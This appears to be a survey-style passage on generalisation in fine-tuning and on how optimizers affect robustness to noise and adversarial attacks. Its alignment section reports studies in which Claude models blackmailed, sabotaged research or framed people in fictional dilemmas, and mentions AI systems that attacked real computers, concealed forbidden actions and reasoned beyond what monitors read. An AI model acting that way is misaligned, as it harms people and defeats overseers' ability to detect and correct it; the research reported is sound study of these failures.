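The rules never varied in Chu and colleagues' training data, so a model that ignored them could reach the same SFT loss as one that followed them. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this caused the collapse. They reproduced the collapse in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where the new rules replaced move names such as "up" and "down" with numbers, letters or symbols.

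A fake version of each test gave the new rules in the prompt but scored answers by the old ones. The fine-tuned models did nearly as well on the fake tests as on the original task, with one exception in the card game. They could still solve the puzzles but kept using the old rules.

Lin and colleagues fixed this by varying the rules during training. For Sokoban, they replaced the names of the four moves with random words in every example and stated in the prompt what each word meant. Success with unseen names rose sharply, and success on the fake tests collapsed, as expected if the model now followed the prompt. Varying the rules didn't help with harder puzzles, such as larger grids, which required training on worked reasoning as well as answers. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on these two tasks.

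This is a strong objection to the claim that SFT can only memorise, but RL still had an advantage in Chu and colleagues' original experiment, where it generalised without varied rules. That advantage matters because a developer can't vary every part of a prompt that might change later. The worked reasoning also came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same tasks.

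Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found a further imbalance. When they trained a 7-billion-weight model on mathematics problems with RL, its average score on twelve other kinds of reasoning task rose from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on the same problems did worse, but it had seen only one correct answer per problem, while RL had sampled eight answers. They therefore gave SFT more:

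| Data for SFT | Examples | Reasoning outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per problem | About 15,000 | Worse than RL |
| As many correct answers as RL had | About 39,000 | Slightly worse than RL |
| As many answers as RL had, right or wrong | About 138,000 | About the same as RL |
| The same number, from a mixture of two models | About 138,000 | Better than RL |

The 98,000 wrong answers surprisingly helped, and Hou and colleagues suggest this is because many of them contain correct intermediate steps. They also had a language model label the methods used in the solutions, which gave 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used these methods more often and solved more problems with them.

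In the best mixture, 90% of the answers came from the model trained with RL and 10% from a larger model. So SFT did better than RL, but it relied on data from a model already trained with RL. Even so, the result means that much of RL's benefit can pass to another model through examples, without the RL loss.

The average score may partly reflect whether a model gives its answers in the expected form, not just how well it reasons. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the original model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and a model fine-tuned on the larger model's answers 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the score of 1.1% suggests that the fine-tuned model often failed to give its answer in the expected form. MMLU-Pro and two other tests account for about 8 of the 10 points that RL added to the average.

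SFT and RL also appear to change a model's internal features differently. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize? (2026)* found that SFT quickly adds specialised features, while RL makes smaller changes and largely preserves those from pretraining. Disabling a small set of features made the RL model worse, and strengthening them in the original model improved its performance on new tasks. Similarly, full fine-tuning of image classifiers can distort good pretrained features and lower accuracy under shift.

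The choice between SFT and RL is hard to settle in general because the experiments differ so much. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT (2026)* notes that some used little SFT training or no long worked reasoning, and that many measured whether a model kept old abilities rather than whether it gained new ones. According to *The Generalization Spectrum (2026)*, comparisons favour RL more consistently as the distribution shift grows, but they mostly divide tasks into familiar and unfamiliar, so they reveal little about how far an ability transfers.

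### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Alignment training is post-training meant to make a model behave well, for example by being honest and accepting human oversight. Nobody can list every situation in which the model will have to do so. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their main tests were fictional dilemmas in which a model working on its own could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of trials.

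Most of its earlier safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools to act with. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned it further on several kinds of data:

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
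| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour did little unless the responses also explained why the behaviour was right. In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. These data look very unlike the test, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling it. Revising the advice also mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and without that revision the rate was 19%.

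A model that rarely misbehaves on the dilemmas may still misbehave elsewhere, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Training on similar dilemmas thus resembles adversarial training that protects against one attack but not another. It can also mislead developers, because they can no longer use the test they trained for to detect the wider problem.

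Other data that looked nothing like the test also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, along with stories about AI systems behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions to safety exercises also made training more effective, even though the exercises required no tools. As with the renamed moves in Sokoban, varying a part of the prompt that had been constant helped.

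Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen. The alignment examples alone didn't determine how the models would generalise. Similarly, an overparameterised network can fit its training data perfectly in many ways, and its starting weights determine which solution it reaches.

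How long such gains last is less certain. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of the documents persisted through later RL, but that RL trained the model to avoid harm. In a separate 2026 project, Anthropic had AI agents develop remedies for ten alignment failures, but didn't test whether the improvements would persist through extensive RL on other tasks. Such RL is a harder test because it may reward a model for getting results by any means.

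*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the same company, is less encouraging. It reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post explains a research team's priorities and isn't a controlled experiment, but it draws on experience with newer models and mentions AI systems that attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with older, smaller models and a few kinds of dilemma. Their results show that training on some data generalises much further than training on other data, which is compatible with most alignment training generalising poorly. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers who read only what a model writes may miss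 some failures.

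## Does the choice of optimizer change how robust a model is?

Developers usually choose an optimizer because it trains quickly and gives good accuracy on clean data. The choice also affects robustness, because optimizers with different implicit biases reach different solutions that fit the training data equally well. Networks trained with SGD tend to withstand noise and small adversarial perturbations better than networks trained with Adam. Adam can do better when the training data contain a strong spurious feature.

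### How Adam changes the step

SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a weight with a small gradient barely moves. Adam divides each weight's step by an estimate of how large its gradients usually are:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + c}$$

Here $m_t$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $v_t$ is a running average of their squares, and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSProp, an older method, makes the same division but uses the latest gradient in place of $m_t$.

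Suppose one weight has a gradient of 10 at every step and another has a gradient of 1. SGD moves the first weight ten times as far. Under Adam, the fractions are 10/10 and 1/1, so both weights move by $\eta$. If the averages cover only the latest gradient, Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient to set the direction. Theorists often study sign descent in place of Adam because its steps don't depend on past gradients.

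### Similar clean accuracy, different robustness

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, trained networks on seven image datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp. They tried a wide range of learning rates for each optimizer and kept the network with the best validation accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, on two of the datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). The noise and L2 attack were stronger on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10, and the pixel attack was limited to 2/255 on both.

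| Dataset | Optimizer | Clean | Gaussian noise | L2 attack | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 90.2 | 74.1 | 37.6 | 21.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 90.7 | 67.5 | 29.6 | 13.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | RMSProp | 90.5 | 70.0 | 25.5 | 14.0 |
| Imagenette | SGD | 89.4 | 67.2 | 44.1 | 14.3 |
| Imagenette | Adam | 89.8 | 29.1 | 31.5 | 6.2 |
| Imagenette | RMSProp | 89.8 | 28.3 | 30.3 | 6.2 |

The three networks' clean accuracy differs by less than a percentage point within each dataset, but the SGD network classifies noisy Imagenette images correctly more than twice as often as the other two. The other five datasets show the same pattern, with a few exceptions at particular attack strengths.

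Rescaling the steps, rather than averaging the gradients, is the likely cause. RMSProp ran without momentum (the running average $m_t$) and still did worse than SGD, while adding momentum to SGD made little difference.

The gap also appeared in a network that recognises spoken commands, and in image networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer. It was small in a pretrained vision transformer, where accuracy under an L2 attack was 6.2% with SGD and 5.1% with Adam. That is a weak test of the optimizer, because the transformer was originally trained with Adam and Ma and colleagues retrained only its final part.

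Choosing SGD over Adam is no substitute for adversarial training. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.9% for the network trained with SGD and 0.2% for the one trained with Adam.

### Frequencies that the label doesn't depend on

Ma and colleagues looked for the cause in parts of the image that a network doesn't need. They split the training images into waves, much as Yin and colleagues had done, and deleted either the highest-frequency waves or the weakest ones. Networks trained on the remainder still did well on unaltered test images, even with more than half of the waves gone. A network trained on complete images may still respond to these "irrelevant frequencies", as Ma and colleagues call them, because doing so hardly changes the training loss.

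To test whether this happens, they divided the frequencies into ten bands with equal numbers of waves and added noise of the same strength to one band of the test images at a time. Noise in the lowest band lowered accuracy by a similar amount for all three optimizers. As the noise moved to higher bands, its effect on networks trained with SGD soon disappeared. Networks trained with Adam and RMSProp remained sensitive, and on CIFAR-100 they were highly vulnerable to noise in the sixth to eighth bands.

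### Two perfect solutions

The band test locates the difference between the networks but doesn't explain how an optimizer produces it. For that, Ma and colleagues analysed a linear model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The loss is half the squared error. If the weights $w$ fit the data perfectly, an attack with an L2 size of up to $\epsilon$ can shift the output by at most $\epsilon \|w\|_2$, so the adversarial risk is

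$$\rho(w) = \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\, \|w\|_2^2$$

The most robust of the perfect solutions is therefore the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Even in a model with two weights, the optimizer can determine which solution training reaches. Suppose every input is $z$ times (10, 1), where $z$ varies across examples, and the target is $10.1z$. Any weights with $10w_1 + w_2 = 10.1$ fit perfectly. The gradient for the first weight is always ten times the gradient for the second, so gradient descent from zero keeps the weights in that ratio and ends at (1, 0.1), with a squared norm of 1.01. Sign descent from zero moves both weights equally and ends at about (0.918, 0.918), with a squared norm of 1.69.

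This table gives the loss under the worst attack of size 1, for three ways of measuring size:

| Attack limit | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Largest change to any input (L∞) | 0.61 | 1.69 |
| Sum of all changes (L1) | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Sign descent gives the less robust model in the first two rows but the more robust one under the L1 limit. Under that limit, the attacker does best by changing only the input with the largest weight, and that weight is smaller in the model trained with sign descent. Even in this tiny model, neither optimizer is better against every attack.

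Gradient descent from zero finds the perfect solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, while sign descent in this example finds the one whose largest weight is smallest. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs of the corresponding result for linear classifiers trained with gradient descent and Adam.

The example also has an irrelevant direction, (1, −10), along which the inputs never vary, so the weights in that direction don't affect the training loss. Gradient descent never moves the weights along it. Sign descent does, because taking the sign of each gradient component changes the direction of the step, and this movement accounts for all of the extra 0.68 in its squared norm. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for three inputs, under assumptions meant to resemble natural images. In their simulation, the adversarial risk was 1.146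 times as high with sign descent as with gradient descent. Gradient descent doesn't produce a perfectly robust model either, because it leaves any random starting weight on an irrelevant frequency unchanged.

Deep networks have no single weight norm with this meaning, so Ma and colleagues multiplied the Lipschitz constants of the layers to get a loose upper limit for the whole network. The limit was lowest for SGD on all seven datasets, but it does little to explain the size of the gap in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the limit was about 4% lower for SGD than for Adam (40.4 versus 41.9), while average accuracy under noise and attack was about 10 points higher (55.7% versus 45.3%).

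### Simplicity bias

The linear example also suggests that SGD might do worse when a shift removes the strongest feature, which here is the first input. That input supplies 99% of the model's output with gradient descent and 91% with sign descent, so without it the models keep only 1% and 9% of their output. Gradient descent does better if the second input disappears instead, because the model then loses only 1% of its output, compared with 9% for sign descent.

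Networks trained with SGD tend to settle on simple solutions, often ones that use only a few of the available features. This tendency is called simplicity bias. Vasudeva and colleagues compared it in gradient descent and Adam by training a small network to classify points in a plane. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The network trained with gradient descent separates the classes with a vertical line, so it uses only the horizontal position. With Adam, the network uses both coordinates and learns a boundary that bends around the left cluster.

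In one of their simulations, the left-hand cluster is centred at (−0.375, 0) and the two right-hand clusters at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The point (−0.05, 0.3) is closest to the upper right-hand cluster, but the vertical line at $x_1 = 0$ puts it in the left-hand class. The bent boundary they analyse for Adam classifies it correctly, because it puts a point on the right whenever $3x_1 + |x_2|$ is positive, and here that value is 0.15. Their proof covers sign descent with unlimited data and a simplified loss, while their experiments used Adam itself.

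Vasudeva and colleagues then compared Adam and SGD on data with spurious features. Adam gave higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. It also did better on handwritten digits with a coloured patch that predicted the label in training but matched the wrong label in the test set. They don't recommend Adam in general, and note that simplicity bias can help on data from the training distribution.

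### Muon and the strength of the spurious feature

The same question arises for Muon, a newer optimizer that developers have adopted for its speed and used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4. Most weights in a network are arranged in matrices, and the update to a matrix can be written as a sum of patterns, each with a strength (its singular value). Muon sets all the strengths to 1, so a pattern with a weak gradient grows as fast as one with a strong gradient. Sign descent does something similar for individual weights.

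In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) describe how Muon changes the order in which a network with two linear layers learns features. The time needed to learn a feature of strength $s$ is proportional to $1/s$ under gradient descent and to $\sqrt{s}$ under a simplified Muon. If two features have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weak feature as the strong one, while the simplified Muon learns the weak feature in half the time it needs for the strong one.

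To test how this affects reliance on a spurious feature, they added one bright pixel to each handwritten-digit image, at a position that depended on the digit. A network could then classify the image using either the digit or the pixel. In the test images, the pixel was removed or moved to the position for another digit. SGD networks relied on the digit alone for much longer than Muon networks did. By the end of training, when the digit and the pixel disagreed, the SGD network followed the digit more often, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often.

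Making the pixel brighter reversed the ranking, leaving SGD worse than Muon. SGD tends to learn the strongest feature first, which is the digit when the pixel is faint and the pixel when it is bright. The comparison used each network's peak accuracy on digits without the pixel, which a developer could find only with images free of the spurious feature. Dragutinović and colleagues present the result as a challenge to earlier claims that simplicity bias hurts when features are spurious. The result is consistent with the gains that Vasudeva and colleagues report if the spurious features in those datasets are strong, as a background that fills most of a photograph may well be.

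Models trained with Muon can also fail to learn a rule that several tasks share. In another experiment, small transformers learned to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The transformer trained with SGD continued sequences with the unseen step of −2 almost as well as those with the familiar step of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly on the unseen step. The network had only two layers, and Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that SGD is too unstable for training at large scale. The result therefore doesn't give developers of large models a practical reason to switch to SGD.

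### Batch size changes the comparison

*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) argues that Muon's even learning is mostly a property of training on all the data at once. Small batches give noisy gradients, and the noise restores some of the information about gradient size that taking the sign removes. Suppose two gradients are 0.1 and 0.2. Sign descent takes a full step for both. If random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each, the sign is often wrong, and the average steps are 0.08 and 0.16 of a full step. The larger gradient then produces about twice as much movement, as in ordinary gradient descent.

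Their proof covers simplified linear networks, where strong features then come first again. In larger networks they measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a weight matrix uses. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the effective rank of the matrices that control attention rose by about 42% from the smallest batches to the largest. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised total effective rank by only 0.6%. A lower rank suggests simpler features, but whether it makes a network more robust depends on which features remain.

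Small batches don't always restore the order, either. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained on batches, and their Muon networks still learned the pixel early. Small batches can restore the order only when their noise is large compared with the gradients, which probably depends on the task and the stage of training.

These findings are compatible with SGD's advantage in the noise and attack tests. A small attack can add up tiny effects over many weak patterns, so a network that gives those patterns little weight is harder to fool. But when the input contains a large spurious feature, such as a lake behind a bird, it helps if the network has also learned the weaker features. Adam could therefore make the same network less robust to noise but better on Waterbirds. The theory supports this account in simple models, but confirming it would require running both kinds of test on the same large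 networks.

### Optimizers inside adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the problem because its loss directly penalises fragile features. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares SGD, Muon and AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for training against adversarial pixel changes of up to 8/255. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, followed by accuracy under these changes, for the best network saved during training. ViT-B and ViT-L are vision transformers.

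| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 78.6 / 45.8 | 65.2 / 39.6 | 78.0 / 43.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 80.0 / 44.1 | 69.9 / 42.5 | 83.2 / 46.7 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 76.0 / 41.1 | 73.4 / 42.6 | 82.1 / 46.6 |
| ViT-B | 64.7 / 31.0 | 17.9 / 12.1 | 60.7 / 30.4 |
| ViT-L | 70.2 / 34.3 | 17.0 / 12.9 | 60.4 / 31.8 |

SGD gives the most robust network in three rows, and Muon does in the two rows with WideResNets. AdamW's results on the transformers are not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

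Some of these differences may come from the training settings. SGD's robust accuracy falls as the convolutional networks get larger, although larger networks usually gain robustness from adversarial training. Its 44.1% on WideResNet-34-10 is also far below the 55.3% that Huang and colleagues list for the same architecture trained without generated images. A better-tuned SGD run might remove Muon's lead.

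Muon's lead also nearly disappears when the training covers more than one attack. Yan and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 against both pixel and L1 attacks and counted an image as correct only if the network withstood pixel, L1 and L2 attacks. By that measure, SGD scored 37.7%, AdamW 37.2% and Muon 37.9%. This result doesn't fit the paper's summary that Muon outperforms AdamW on WideResNets "by a large margin".

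On ImageNet, SGD did better than the other two on the same combined measure, scoring 20.2% compared with 16.2% for Muon and 2.5% for AdamW. That test used 2,000 images and one architecture, and Yan and colleagues think Muon needs more tuning at this scale.

Sign descent's advantage under L1 attacks in the linear example doesn't appear consistently here. After training against pixel attacks alone, AdamW had higher L1 accuracy than SGD on PreActResNet-18 (10.1% vs. 8.1%) but lower on WideResNet-34-10 (4.4% vs. 8.0%).

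Yan and colleagues explain Muon's stability with a limit on how far each layer can stretch its input. Every Muon update has a stretching factor of about 1, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, keeps the updates from accumulating without end. With weight decay $\lambda$ and exact updates, the stretching factor of a layer $W$ obeys

$$\|W_t\|_2 \le \max\left\{\|W_0\|_2,\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\right\}$$

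The experiments used $\lambda = 0.0005$, so the formula's limit on how much each layer can stretch its input is 2,000-fold. That is too high to explain the trained networks' robustness, and Yan and colleagues describe the limit as a structural property rather than a tight guarantee.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Another way to change the optimizer is to make it prefer flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this by minimising the highest loss near the current weights:

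$$\min_w \; \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L(w + v)$$

Here $v$ is a change to the weights and $\rho$ is its largest allowed size. As in adversarial weight perturbation, one of the remedies for robust overfitting, the optimizer computes the gradient at nearby weights with a higher loss and applies it to the original weights.

Yan and colleagues used SAM in adversarial training. The table shows percent accuracy under attack for the best network saved during training, then for the final one. The middle row uses the combined measure for three attacks.

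| Network and training attack | SGD | Muon | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, pixel | 44.1 → 37.2 | 46.7 → 43.8 | 46.1 → 46.2 |
| WideResNet-34-10, pixel and L1 | 37.7 → 31.4 | 37.9 → 37.1 | 40.6 → 40.5 |
| ViT-B, pixel | 31.0 → 26.2 | 30.4 → 19.9 | 28.1 → 28.5 |

Networks trained with SAM lost almost no robustness late in training, which supports the idea that robust overfitting is related to sharp solutions. But on ViT-B, the best SAM network was less robust than the best SGD network, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower. If a developer already stops training at the best epoch, switching from SGD to SAM would improve the WideResNet but make the ViT-B worse.

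The extra gradient adds relatively little to the cost of adversarial training. One WideResNet run took 12% longer with SAM than with Muon.

SAM may also improve robustness without adversarial changes to the training images. Ma and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wei, Zhu and Zhang, who showed that SAM can produce robust models in linear classification.

### Does flatness cause robustness?

One reason to expect a connection is that a network's first layer multiplies inputs by weights, so changing a weight can have the same effect as changing an input. For example, with a weight of 2 and an input of 3, raising the weight by 0.1 or the input by 0.15 adds 0.3 to the result. A network that tolerates changes to its weights should therefore tolerate some changes to its inputs.

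However, the usual measure of sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, can change while the model's outputs stay the same. For example, a model might compute $abx$, where the correct answer is $x$ and the loss is half the squared error. The weights $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ give identical outputs for every input, so they are equally robust. But at $x = 1$, the largest curvature is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. ReLU networks have the same problem, because multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the output unchanged. Sharpness can therefore predict robustness only among networks whose training keeps the scales of their layers' weights comparable.

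Flatness also depends on which loss is measured. In Pan's study of catastrophic overfitting, the training loss was almost flat along the line from the robust weights to the weights after collapse, even though the model lost most of its robustness along the way.

In a more controlled comparison that varied only the learning rate, Zimmer and Karame (2025, *Tuning for Two Adversaries*) found that networks with sharper solutions also had a loss that curved more strongly as the input changed.

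The learning rate affects sharpness because gradient descent with large steps can't settle in a narrow valley. If the loss has curvature $h$ along some direction, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the bottom by $1 - \eta h$, so the distance grows once $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 can't stay in a valley with curvature above 20, but with a rate of 0.001 it can settle in one with a curvature of nearly 2,000.

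### Two attacks that call for opposite learning rates

Zimmer and Karame asked whether ordinary hyperparameters could protect a model whose weights the attacker can't see. Such an attacker has two main options. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains similar networks, called surrogates, finds adversarial examples for them, and hopes that the target misclassifies those examples too. In a query attack, the attacker sends many altered images to the target and uses its outputs to refine the alterations.

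The networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD, and the attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The transfer attack used ten surrogate models, and the query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries per image.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
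| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |

A low learning rate makes a model more robust to transfer attacks but less robust to query attacks. Zimmer and Karame attribute both effects to smoothness. A high learning rate produces a smoother model, so a query attack has to change the image more to change the model's answer. But the attacker's surrogate models are also smooth, so their gradients point in similar directions to the target's, and adversarial examples made on them work on the target too. A low learning rate produces a less smooth model that shares fewer of the surrogates' weaknesses.

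Weight decay and batch size involve a similar conflict. Lower weight decay and larger batches improved accuracy under transfer attacks, while higher weight decay and smaller batches tended to help against query attacks. Lowering momentum, however, helped against transfer attacks and made almost no difference under query attacks. The gain was tiny for networks trained on the full dataset, whose accuracy under transfer attack never exceeded 4% at any momentum setting.

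Zimmer and Karame got a better compromise by dividing the training images among several networks and averaging their outputs. After they searched over 100 combinations of settings, five such networks together had 87% clean accuracy, 62% under transfer attack and 44% under query attack. The best single network from a similar search also had 87% clean accuracy, but only 51% and 30% under the two attacks.

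The protection against transfer attacks may be fragile. The surrogates used default settings, so an attacker who guessed that the target had a low learning rate could train surrogates to match. A white-box attacker wouldn't need surrogates. Adversarial training gave much higher scores on a single network, 69% under transfer attack and 68% under query attack, with 86% clean accuracy. It can take up to 40 hours per model on a graphics processor, while choosing a different learning rate takes no extra computation once someone has found a good one.

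The learning-rate results suggest that part of the robustness gap between SGD and Adam could come from the learning rate rather than the update rule. Ma and colleagues chose each optimizer's learning rate by clean validation accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 gave 0.2 for SGD and 0.0002 for Adam. These numbers aren't directly comparable because Adam rescales its steps, but two rates that are equally good for clean accuracy may not produce equally smooth networks. Zimmer and Karame also cite a study they published with Andreina earlier in 2025, in which the choice of optimizer made only a minimal difference to robustness.

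## Can a training rule be learned that produces robust models?

SGD, Adam and Muon were designed to train networks quickly, so any robustness they bring is a side effect. A computer could instead search for an update rule, scoring each candidate by how robust its models are. A similar search over image transformations, aimed at clean accuracy, produced AutoAugment, and other researchers have evolved loss functions. Learned update rules have made small networks more resistant to image noise. There is little good evidence that they can protect a network against adversarial attacks without adversarial training.

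### How a learned optimizer works

A learned optimizer is an update rule with adjustable parameters of its own. Usually it is a tiny neural network that runs once for every weight of the model at every training step. The one in Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), *Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise*, has a single hidden layer of 32 units. Its inputs for each weight include:

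- the weight's gradient, and running averages of past gradients over five different time spans
- the weight's value, and the logarithm of its size
- several functions of the number of training steps so far
- the size of the layer that the weight belongs to

The network returns two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the weight moves by

$$0.001\, a\, e^{0.001\, b}$$

$a$ sets the direction of the step and $b$ adjusts its length, which doubles when $b$ rises by about 700. Because the rule takes the weight's value and the step number as inputs, it can imitate weight decay or a falling learning rate if either is useful.

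Inner training uses this rule to fit a model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - U\left(\nabla_w L(w_t, x_{\text{train}}, y_{\text{train}}), \ldots;\, \phi\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is the model's weights after $t$ steps, $U$ is the learned rule, $\phi$ is the rule's own parameters, and the dots stand for its other inputs. Outer training, also called meta-training, adjusts $\phi$ so that the models turn out well. Metz and colleagues scored the rule on altered validation images:

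$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L\left(w_t(\phi),\, n(x_{\text{valid}}),\, y_{\text{valid}}\right)\right]$$

The function $n$ adds noise to an image, and $T$ is the number of inner steps. The noise appears only in the outer objective, so the model trains on clean images.

### Scoring a rule on noisy data

The two-weight model that distinguished gradient descent from sign descent can show why this might work. Its inputs are always multiples of (10, 1), and any weights with $10w_1 + w_2 = 10.1$ fit perfectly. Here the rule moves each weight against its gradient $g$ by an amount proportional to $|g|^k$, where $k$ is the only outer parameter. The rule is gradient descent when $k = 1$ and sign descent when $k = 0$. The last column shows results with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to each input.

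| $k$ | Final weights | Validation loss, clean | Validation loss, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.92, 0.92) | 0 | 0.211 |
| 0.5 | (0.98, 0.31) | 0 | 0.132 |
| 1 | (1.00, 0.10) | 0 | 0.126 |

An outer objective that uses clean validation data can't distinguish the three training rules. With noisy validation data, it favours gradient descent, although none of the three models trained on noisy examples.

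To improve $k$, outer training needs to know how the score changes with it. In principle, a program could calculate this by working backwards through every inner step, but over thousands of steps the resulting gradients become extremely noisy. Most researchers therefore use evolution strategies, which only require running the rule and looking at the result. The program draws random changes $\epsilon_i$ to the outer parameters, tries each change in both directions, and combines the results:

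$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \frac{1}{2 s^2 n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[J(\phi+\epsilon_i) - J(\phi-\epsilon_i)\right]\epsilon_i$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the changes and $n$ is how many the program draws. Starting from $k = 0.5$ with $s = 0.1$ and a single change of 0.1, the program trains one model with $k = 0.6$ and another with $k = 0.4$. Their noisy losses are 0.129 and 0.137, so the estimated slope is −0.038 and the program raises $k$.

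Each estimate takes at least two training runs, which requires a lot of computation when a run lasts 10,000 steps. Outer training therefore usually updates the rule after a short segment of a run. Short segments favour rules that make quick progress at first, so Metz and colleagues lengthened them from 100 to 10,000 inner steps over the course of outer training. They used a cluster of 256 machines, and some of their outer training runs still failed to converge.

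### A rule trained to resist Gaussian noise

Metz and colleagues' inner model was a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with about 66,000 weights. In their first experiment, they computed the outer objective on validation images with added Gaussian noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

The baseline for the learned rule was Adam, with its learning rate tuned on the same noise as in the test. After about 500 outer steps, the rule's models had a lower loss on noisy images than models trained with Adam on clean images. After about 600, they also did better than models trained with Adam on images with the same noise, so at this noise level, changing the update rule worked better than adding the noise to Adam's training data.

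With clean training images, the learned rule beat Adam at every noise level tested, but above about 0.08 it did worse than Adam with noisy training images. Using the learned rule on noisy images gave the best results, which is surprising because outer training had never run the rule on noisy training data.

This experiment does not control for the possibility that the rule is simply a better optimizer than Adam. If Metz and colleagues had scored a rule on clean validation images, it might also have beaten Adam on noisy ones. They added that control in their second experiment.

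### Mixed results on other corruptions

The second experiment used nine of the common corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. The outer objective included seven of them (Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness and contrast) at the three mildest of the five severities. Metz and colleagues held out the other two, frosted glass blur and fog, to test whether the robustness would carry over to them. To save computation, they tracked only four of the nine during outer training. The table compares the rule with a second learned rule whose outer objective used clean images. Both rules trained models on clean images.

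| Corruption | In the outer objective? | Did scoring on corrupted images help? |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | Yes | Yes |
| Brightness | Yes | No |
| Frosted glass blur | No | Yes |
| Fog | No | Probably not |

The fog result is uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. It first says that the robust rule beat Adam and the other learned rule on everything except brightness, then that the other learned rule was the best of the three on both fog and brightness. The abstract reports an improvement on half of the held-out corruptions, which fits the second statement because only two were held out.

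If so, the pattern resembles what Yin and colleagues found for noise in the training data, which helped with corruptions of fine detail and hurt with fog. Five of the seven corruptions in the outer objective are noise or blur, which may have pushed the rule toward this pattern. But brightness was also in the objective and didn't improve. Metz and colleagues think the nine corruptions are too different for a rule learned on some to carry over easily to the rest.

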